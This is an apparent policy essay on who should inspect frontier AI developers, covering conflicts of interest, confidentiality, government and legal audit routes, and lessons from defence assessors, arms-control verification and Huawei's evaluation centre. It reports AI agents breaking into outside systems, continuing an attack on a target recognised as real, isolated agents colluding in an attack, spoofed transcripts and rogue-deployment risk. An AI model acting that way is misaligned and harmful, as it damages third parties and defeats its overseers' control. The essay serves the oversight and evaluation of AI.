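A developer will show its secrets only to an inspector it trusts. But most of the qualities that earn that trust also make the inspector less convincing to the public, which has little reason to believe an inspector that seems close to the developer.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and only the people evaluating a model can see its answers. METR checks new employees' backgrounds and references, then uses mock questioning to help them practise not giving anything away. It also keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

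A developer would find this reassuring. But under the same policy, staff should not use non-public information to comment on AI companies, and should avoid sweeping statements about a company's abilities outside official communications. These rules are sensible, but they prevent the outsiders who know most about a developer from talking freely about it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works out of a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules. That standard would be hard to meet in such a small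 field, but METR could apply it to individuals by assigning each inspection only to staff without close ties to the company's employees.

Staying on good terms with AI developers is a bigger problem for METR than money. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But developers supply the model access and computing credits METR uses, and it can't inspect a company without that company's permission. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has plenty of other funding, but it is harder to argue that METR is operationally independent of Anthropic.

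Some other inspectors have more obvious commercial ties. Accenture, which will evaluate Anthropic's models, also sells services that help companies adopt Claude. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work can still make a model safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent assessment.

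### Matching access to vetting

The four levels of access call for different checks on the inspector and different limits on what it can do:

| Access | Whom to admit | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Any competent organization that proves its identity and signs a confidentiality agreement | A spending cap, and keys that expire when the test ends |
| Queries with safeguards off | Named individuals, after a search of criminal and security records | A log of every query, a short time limit, and a supervised room for the most dangerous subjects |
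| Internal records and staff interviews | People who hold no shares in the developer or its rivals and have declared their personal ties | Company equipment, access limited to the question at hand, and a gap before similar work for a rival |
| Weights | Very few people, with checks like those for a security clearance | The developer's premises, two people present, and no copies |

The third row differs from the second in more than strictness, because the risks are different. Somebody who tests whether a model can help with biological weapons might misuse it, so a search of government records is useful. Somebody who reads a company's internal records is more likely to leak a secret or go easy on a friend, and a criminal record check won't reveal either risk.

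The requirements for an inspector should depend on the model as well as the level of access. For a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which leaked through a vendor, a developer should apply the second row's requirements even to access limited to ordinary queries.

The easiest safeguards are limits on the inspector's access key. A thief used METR's stolen key for three weeks, and a low spending cap would have stopped the thief much sooner. METR (2026) also reports that attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. An inspector with several clients is an attractive target because one break-in could expose all of them. In separate three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. A developer would want notes on such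 weaknesses to stay on its own equipment until it had fixed them.

Logging is more awkward because logs are the only way to tell whether a tester misused an unguarded model, but they also give the developer a copy of the inspector's private test questions. The developer's security staff could hold the logs, open them only when they suspect misuse, and keep them away from anyone who trains models. The inspector would still have to trust the developer to follow these rules, unless a third party held the logs.

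Supervised rooms suit work with model weights but not interviews, because an engineer is unlikely to criticize a manager's safety decision in front of someone from the legal department.

Time limits can also end an investigation too early. A week is enough to run a prepared set of biology questions, but not to find out why a model attacked a stranger's computer. METR thinks that could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants outside investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Each key or password should therefore expire after a set time, but the developer should be able to renew it so that the investigation can last as long as the question requires.

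Anthropic's study of its own incidents shows why investigators need to run the models as well as read transcripts. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the incident from points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the company concluded that the original stop may have been luck.

### The government route

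Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the US government an early inspector of models with advanced hacking ability. President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and it gave agencies 60 days to create the inspection process.

The order's process starts with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack, and a threshold score. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. If the director decides that it does, the model is a covered frontier model, and the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order requires rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity,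 insider risk and intellectual property to protect the developer while the government has access.

The 30 days were a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

The order left the details to a framework that the administration finished in August but has not published. Outsiders therefore don't know which officials can use a covered model, whether they get it without safeguards, or what happens if the NSA finds something alarming on day 29. The order rules out mandatory licensing, so formally the developer could still release the model.

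#### The case for the NSA

The NSA can judge some things that a private inspector can't. It knows which methods work against well-defended systems, and its staff already have clearances. It has no product to sell and doesn't depend on fees from developers. A classified test is also harder for a developer to train on, by accident or on purpose.

Early access also gives defenders a head start. The order directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that reviewing a model early may reveal vulnerabilities, or ways to abuse the model, sooner.

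But it identifies several gaps. A developer can decline to take part, the government may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about every leading model also gives hackers a reason to attack the federal systems that hold them.

#### The critics' case

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA protects American systems, but it also exploits software flaws to spy on other countries. If a model finds a valuable flaw during the review, the agency will have reason both to get it fixed and to keep it secret.

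The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also criticizes the lack of published criteria for trusted partners.

The second omission raises fears of favouritism. Vigliarolo (2026) reports in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that the government's say over early access worried policy experts from the day Trump signed the order. A bank that gets a covered model early can repair its systems before other banks do. A security company can build a product around what it learns. If officials leave out a company that has criticized them, the company has no published rule to cite in a complaint and may not learn that anyone considered it.

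The evidence that officials would play favourites is circumstantial. In June the Commerce Department decided which American organizations could get Mythos 5 back. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute, a decision that has had mixed results in court. Neither episode involved choosing partners under the order, but they make the fear reasonable. Developers can play favourites too. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for a limited group of partners two months before the order existed, and a company that chooses its own testers can leave out critics it dislikes.

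The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. It also proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't rely on developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But because they rely on the government, they would be better at catching the NSA's technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The government should publish the criteria first, since doing so would cost almost nothing and wouldn't reveal any secrets.

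### The private route

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers the four incidents in which Claude got into other organizations' systems. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators. That permission is important because an employee who had to clear every answer with a lawyer would tell an investigator little beyond what was already in the documents.

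On December 5, 2026, METR's home page featured no report on these incidents. The page doesn't list everything METR publishes, and Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, so the investigation may still be continuing. Until METR reports, the public has only Anthropic's account of why Claude behaved as it did.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was much quicker. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR spent six days at OpenAI without payment and published its findings on August 26. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so an inspector who received only transcripts might have believed the false ones.

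#### What inspectors may publish

In October Anthropic gave METR standing access to the company, in addition to the investigation. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information, as EconoTimes notes. The terms have varied a good deal from one inspection to the next:

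| Inspection | Access | Developer's power over the report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, October | One internal report | Veto and redaction | Published, with no redactions |
| METR's assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | The internal report and extensive private data | Redaction, which METR may disclose | Published, without most of the best evidence |
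| METR's investigation of Claude's four incidents | Transcripts and staff | Not public | No report on METR's home page by December 5 |
| Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI | Models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Redaction, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports planned |

METR had the weakest rights in the October review, but nothing it wrote was redacted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that METR saw only the internal report and that the review was fairly lightweight. In November, METR saw much more, including information that Anthropic thought could help its competitors. Wider access can include sensitive information, so a heavily redacted report may come from a better inspection than an unredacted one.

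METR could tell readers when its findings depended on redacted evidence and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it had trouble describing some redactions without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

METR did use its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This criticism is fairly mild, and nobody yet knows how Anthropic would react to a finding that it should stop training a model.

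Apollo's six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months under an unusual rule about interviews. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also prevents Apollo from publishing an engineer's concern on the engineer's word alone.

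#### Why announcing an inspection matters

A veto does less damage if the public knows that an inspection took place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous and an inspector judges 90% of each kind correctly. The inspector would clear 72 safe models and 2 dangerous ones, and give bad reports on 8 safe models and 18 dangerous ones. Now suppose that developers veto every bad report, and that another 100 models with the same mix get no inspection.

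| What the public sees | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| A favourable report | 2 in 74, or 3% |
| No report after an announced inspection | 18 in 26, or 69% |
| No report, and no way to know whether anyone inspected | 38 in 126, or 30% |

If a developer announces an inspection in advance and then vetoes the report, readers learn almost as much from the missing report as they would from a bad one. Without the announcement, they can't tell whether a report was vetoed or the model was never inspected. So an inspector that can't get rid of the veto should at least insist on the right to announce when it starts work.

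A developer that can veto reports could also hire several inspectors in secret and publish only the most favourable report. With three inspectors whose mistakes are independent, a dangerous model's chance of getting at least one favourable report rises from 10% to 27% (1 − 0.9³). The chance that a model with a favourable report is dangerous rises from about 3% to 6%.

#### What happens if the developer changes its mind

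Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Both points are largely right. Six people can't follow everything that happens in a company like Anthropic, though they can examine a few important questions well. Anthropic could also end the arrangement after an unfavorable report. That would do some damage to its reputation, particularly since it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a company under enough commercial pressure might do it anyway.

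A private inspector can still compare companies in a way no developer can. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined internal AI agents at four rival developers in early 2026. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. Each developer would have been reluctant to show the others what METR saw.

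### Inspections required by law

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first US state law to require this. A developer that dislikes its auditor's findings will still have to be audited, whereas it could end a voluntary arrangement.

How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors have to judge. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Its auditors would have checked whether a developer had complied with the bill, listed any violations and assessed the developer's internal controls. Such an audit can catch a company that breaks its own safety rules, but it is less useful against a company that writes weak rules and follows them. Auditors in Illinois will face the same difficulty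 if they mainly check whether developers follow their own safety plans. They will also need experience that few people outside the developers have today, which is a reason to start training them well before 2028.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers model inspection in more detail. Companies can sign it to show they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model that could pose a serious risk to society, a signatory has to get independent outsiders to evaluate it. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, protect information properly, and agree to keep commercial secrets.

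The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. A public call lasting 20 business days would count as looking. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

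The code also gives outside researchers rights after a model's release. Signatories must give some of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer chooses the researchers but has to publish its selection criteria, which the US government hasn't done for trusted partners. The developer can't train on the researchers' test questions without permission or retaliate against good-faith research, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

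The AI Act itself goes further than the code. It is the only one of these arrangements that lets someone other than the developer both choose the inspector and force the company to give access. The European Commission can evaluate a model if it suspects a serious risk or can't get enough information from the company, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses.

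### Who chooses, who pays and what comes out

| Route | Who selects the inspector | Who pays | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The order names the agencies; the developer decides whether to take part | US taxpayers | Nothing that the order guarantees |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Largely METR's funders; developers supply access and credits | METR's conclusions, with some evidence removed |
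| Illinois audits, if they follow ordinary auditing practice | The developer | The developer | Probably a summary or redacted report |
| EU code of practice | The developer, from people who meet the code's requirements | Mostly the developer, which must supply access and resources | Evaluators' findings, subject to confidentiality |
| The European Commission's own evaluation | The Commission | EU taxpayers, possibly with a fee from the developer | What the Commission can release without exposing trade secrets |

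Government inspection is best for testing hacking ability, because the NSA knows things it can't share with a private inspector. It is a poor way to reassure the public, which won't see the test or the result. A nonprofit working inside the company is more useful for questions about a developer's training, monitoring and internal decisions. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who cautions that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face has an interest here, since it is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but the point is a good one, because a second inspector can repeat a documented test even without seeing the first one's notes.

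The most useful thing the law could do is stop developers from choosing their own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this idea in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

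Assigning inspectors at random would be harder with AI, because few inspectors are qualified and some already know a rival developer's secrets. Judging whether a model would deceive its developer is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. A regulator could let each developer reject one assigned inspector for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest. Central payment and repeat checks would be easier to copy, and developers could fund both without waiting for a law.

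## Whether one organization may do both

A developer that has found a good inspector may want the same organization to build the test environment. Irregular did both jobs for its clients in 2026, and UK AISI does both in its own tests. The traditional objection is that this violates separation of duties, the rule that nobody should certify their own work. Companies follow the same rule when they don't let the employee who pays the bills check the accounts.

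The rule allows a firm to build a network and then measure how well a model attacks it, because the firm is judging a model that somebody else made. The firm breaks the rule if it also vouches that the network is sealed, or investigates its own network after a model has got out.

### Why developers combine the roles

One of Irregular's exercises tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal from a company's database. According to Irregular, the model had to explore the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. The builder of such an exercise has to plant the keys and decide what counts as detection, and can therefore tell whether a model solved the problem or stumbled on a shortcut. Another firm might miss that difference if it saw only the score.

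The builder also has an advantage in monitoring. Irregular points out that existing tools flag most of a model's permitted attacks as suspicious, so a useful monitor has to account for how the particular test works.

Combining the roles can speed up the response to an accident. In July, UK AISI's evaluators could stop their test without another company's agreement. But the alert that prompted them came from AISI's security team, not from the evaluators themselves. A large organization can get some of the benefit of separation by giving security and testing to different teams, but this is harder for a firm of about 50 people.

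Strict separation could also leave too few people to do the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical because so few people have the expertise. Each extra organization also creates another chance for a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular.

### What a combined role puts at risk

A firm that does both jobs has a reason not to find its own mistakes. If a model gets onto the open internet during a test, its score may no longer measure what the client paid to learn, and the firm may have to repeat the work.

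After an accident, the firm also has to judge how much of the fault was the model's. In its postmortem, Irregular plays down the models' part. It says the incident reveals nothing "particularly notable" about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the website was so badly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That is a fair point about capabilities, but it doesn't settle how the models behaved. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it was attacking was real, and continued. A firm whose clients are the developers has a reason to judge their models leniently, as well as itself.

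Outsiders can't easily correct such an account. Woodward complained to The Record that the postmortem gives no dates, doesn't name anyone responsible for the fixes and offers no criteria for checking whether they worked.

A combined role also makes deliberate theft easier. An inspector who wants to steal a developer's secrets needs a way to get them out unnoticed, and one who also builds the containment could leave such a way open. If the firm has several clients, one dishonest employee could steal from all of them.

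*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats it as obvious that an organization shouldn't provide services to developers and later audit them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends restricting the other services an auditor may sell, publishing a register of conflicts, and making people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits.

The evaluators' own standard is looser. AEF-1, the standard of an association of AI testing organizations called the AI Evaluator Forum, includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic,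 one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, but the correct answer to the AEF-1 question was still "No".

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose any stake held in them by a competitor of the company they evaluate, but it doesn't forbid such stakes. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman cites a rule for the panels that write American heart-treatment guidelines, under which a member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote. An AI evaluator with a similar conflict could run tests and leave the conclusions to someone else.

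### US defence cybersecurity assessors

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, governed by 32 CFR Part 170, uses private firms to assess whether US defence contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. Many people who know how to assess a network also earn money helping companies prepare for assessments. eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* bars people from helping to assess any company that they prepared for an assessment within the previous three years.

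eCFR lets a certified professional advise some companies and join the teams that assess others, but not do both for the same company. A more senior assessor must make the final decisions.

eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* also requires checks on the assessors themselves. The firm submits the foreign-ownership form, goes through a government review, and then reports any change within 15 business days. Staff who take part in assessments undergo a federal background investigation that doesn't lead to a security clearance. Those who aren't eligible for the investigation can meet an equivalent standard that the Pentagon sets. AI developers lack a government check like this for people who do sensitive but unclassified work.

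Government assessors then examine the firm's own network before the firm may assess anyone else's. Each team needs at least two people, and someone outside the team reviews the quality of its work. The single body that accredits the firms must pass the same ownership and network checks.

An AI developer could copy the three-year rule by treating a builder as a consultant. A firm that built a test environment or advised on it couldn't certify its isolation, but could certify that of a rival developer's environment. Irregular has built environments for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so it could keep building for them but couldn't certify containment for any of them until three years after its last job for that company. This would work with only two capable firms in the industry, provided that neither built for every developer.

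The comparison is weakest in the kind of assessment involved. The assessors check a contractor's network against a fixed set of requirements, and the network does not act to defeat them. AI containment has no agreed requirements yet, and a new model can invalidate an old result. The accreditation body has to renew its own network assessment every three years, which would be far too seldom for a hacking test. The rule also doesn't reduce an assessor's wish to be hired again, because the client still chooses and pays the firm.

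### Nuclear warhead verification

Under some possible arms-control treaties, one country would declare that a sealed container holds a warhead, and another would check the claim without learning how the warhead works. The measuring equipment would have an information barrier, which hides the detailed readings and displays only an agreed fact, such as whether the amount of nuclear material is above a threshold.

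Both countries have reason to distrust this equipment. The host, which owns the warhead, has to certify that the equipment won't reveal secrets. The inspecting country has to authenticate it, which Tolk (2007) defines as verifying that it works as specified and that nobody has tampered with the results. Neither country can do the other's check, and each wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private.

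*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a way around this. The two countries design the equipment together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take at least one other home to examine. The countries test the chosen copy together before using it.

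Suppose the host makes five copies and secretly rigs some of them. It gets away with this only if the inspectors measure with a rigged copy and take home none. If they always detect tampering in a copy they take home, the host's chances are:

| Copies rigged | Host succeeds if inspectors take one home | Host succeeds if inspectors take two home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% |
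| 4 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

A developer could use the same trick against a dishonest builder. The builder would supply several copies of the test environment, and the developer would run the test in one while an outside security firm took another apart to look for a backdoor that would stay closed during an ordinary test. Software is easy to copy, but the copy wouldn't include the surrounding network. Irregular's machines had an open internet connection, which a copy in another building might not have had, so somebody would still have to test the connection on site.

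*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles the secret readings and the inspecting country supply the software that runs on it. Each party then controls the part it worries about most. This resembles having a contractor write a hacking exercise and the developer run it on its own machines.

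The analogy fails because METR has less bargaining power than a country in a treaty. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both countries are committed to the treaty and either can veto the equipment. They also expect the host to behave better because it will be the inspector on a later visit. METR has no model for Anthropic to inspect in return, and if METR rejected the arrangements for a test, Anthropic could release its model anyway. A warhead also stays in its container during the measurement, so the method includes no protection for people outside the test. The method isn't proven even for warheads, as MacArthur and colleagues concede that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood".

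### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, owned and paid for the centre that inspected its equipment for British phone networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Oxfordshire in 2010 to look for weaknesses in that equipment. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes how the government kept control. All permanent staff needed Developed Vetting, the highest of Britain's main security clearance levels, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved their work programme. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

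The centre also officially aimed to help Huawei improve its engineering, so it was advising the company it inspected. It still produced damning evidence. In 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and cybersecurity competence, according to the law firm Skadden (2019). The board didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, although Britain had set up the centre partly because it worried about a foreign power.

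In 2020 the centre's 39 staff produced 30 reports, and Huawei repaired every vulnerability they reported. But the board saw "no overall improvement" in how well Huawei's software engineering and security met the NCSC's expectations.

Huawei still controlled some of what the inspectors needed. It was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware they requested in 2020, though the board was satisfied that this did no harm. The board was more concerned that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The annual audit also didn't cover who could get into the centre's computers.

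The inspectors also had to check that the source code they read matched the software in British networks. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied matching code for eight product builds and promised to do so for all official releases from December. AI inspectors face the same problem when a developer keeps changing a model after they have tested it.

American sanctions threatened the centre more than Huawei's ownership did. They reduced its productivity, and Huawei and the NCSC had to move it into a new company to keep it going. In July 2020 the NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that new American rules would make those products too hard to check. After that, the public could no longer follow the centre's work. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a *Telegraph* report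 that the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, had shelved the next annual report.

This case is encouraging for evaluators who work inside a developer or take its money, because Huawei funded the centre and still didn't get a favourable report. But Britain could keep Huawei's equipment out of its phone networks, and it has much less power over an American AI developer. The centre inspected only one company, so its staff had no rival's secrets to leak. It also never had to contain anything that acted on its own, so its record can't show whether an inspector should build test environments.

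### When one organization may hold both roles

One organization may reasonably both build the environment for a hacking test and judge the model, as long as somebody else tests the isolation beforehand and investigates any escape.

The investigation is harder to hand over completely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, an effort few other developers could match. An outside investigator could let the developer do the search, then check a random sample of the transcripts it dismissed.

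The organization should also be free to report that a test failed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends accepting "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that companies can't pass by withholding information. A builder that also inspects needs this option for its own mistakes. The developer should pay for the work whatever the result, so that the builder doesn't lose money by admitting that its network leaked.

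Some combinations are still too risky. An organization shouldn't hold both roles if the weights will be on its machines, because it could then copy them through a route it controls. It also shouldn't judge safeguards it helped design.

### Four invented candidates

Suppose an American developer wants to test the hacking ability of an unreleased model with its filters off. The weights will stay on the developer's servers, and nothing in the test is classified. The developer needs someone to build and run the network that the model will attack. It also wants an inspector to judge the model and read internal records on how well the company monitors its own AI agents.

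Each candidate has tried to find ten hidden internet routes in a practice network:

| | Pinewell, a domestic firm | Sorrel, a foreign-founded firm | An allied government's institute | Larkfield, a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Found all ten routes; has never judged a model | Found nine; writes the most realistic exercises | Found all ten; has tested many models | Found four; good at interviews and records |
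| Ownership | Two American founders | US parent; an American fund has 60% and the Estonian founders 40% | A foreign government | No owners; donors pay for its work |
| Vetting | Ordinary employment checks, no clearances | Ordinary checks in both countries | Clearances from its own government | Ordinary checks; a third of researchers are foreign nationals |
| Jurisdiction | United States | United States and Estonia | Abroad, and hard to sue in American courts | United States |
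| Independence | Gets 70% of its income from this developer | The fund also owns part of a rival developer | Takes no money from developers | Takes no fees, but one researcher is discussing a job with the developer |

#### Pinewell

Pinewell may build and run the network. It has shown that it can find open routes, and its lack of clearances hardly matters because its staff won't handle weights or classified information. The developer should require insurance and have someone else attack the network before the first run.

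Pinewell shouldn't be the inspector. It has no experience of judging models, and an unfavourable report could cost it most of its income.

The first result would change if the exercise reproduced a real government network from classified plans. A government laboratory would then be the better choice, because Pinewell would need a sponsor, a facility clearance and cleared engineers, and getting them could take most of a year.

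#### Sorrel

Although Sorrel's exercises make it the most tempting candidate for both roles, it should write the exercise and let Pinewell run it, because one missed route is enough to let a model out. Sorrel's Estonian founders are a minor concern, since the exercise gives them no access to the developer's secrets. If engineers in Tallinn will read the model's transcripts, the developer should first check whether it needs an export licence.

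The American fund is a bigger problem. Sorrel could score the model on its own exercise, but it shouldn't read the developer's internal records while its main owner has a stake in a rival.

If the fund sold that stake, Sorrel could become the inspector too, with access to the records limited to staff in the United States. It still couldn't certify the isolation of an exercise it had written.

#### The allied institute

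The institute is the only candidate that may hold both roles now. It is competent in both, its staff have clearances, and it doesn't depend on developers for money. A foreign government openly controls it, so the developer needs to decide what that government may learn rather than look for hidden owners.

This would be acceptable if an outside firm tested the isolation before each model's first run, the developer promised to compensate third parties, and a written agreement specified which agencies and countries may see the results. The developer should keep its most sensitive internal records out of the inspection or have Larkfield inspect them.

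An American order like the one of June 12 could end the institute's access to the model within hours, even if the institute had done its work well. So a developer that relies on the institute should have a domestic replacement ready.

#### Larkfield

Larkfield missed six of the ten routes, so it shouldn't build the network. Good vetting or independence can't make up for that. But Larkfield is well suited to reading records and interviewing staff.

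The researcher who is discussing a job should take no part in the inspection. The developer should also ask whether Larkfield's main donors own shares in AI companies, because AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose this, as Bak-Coleman points out. The developer may need an export licence for some of the foreign researchers to take part in interviews about training methods, or Larkfield could instead send colleagues who are American citizens or permanent residents.

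If Larkfield had helped design the developer's monitoring last year, a rule like the Pentagon's would bar it from judging that monitoring for another two years, though it could still judge the model.

#### Putting the assignment together

The developer could use all four, with Sorrel writing the exercise, Pinewell running it, the institute attacking the isolation, and Larkfield inspecting the model and the records. Each would do what it does best, and nobody would certify their own work. But the developer would have to manage four contracts and make sure all four worked from the same written description of the network.

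A developer that can't manage so many relationships could ask the institute to do both jobs, and could pay Pinewell to try to break out of the institute's network.
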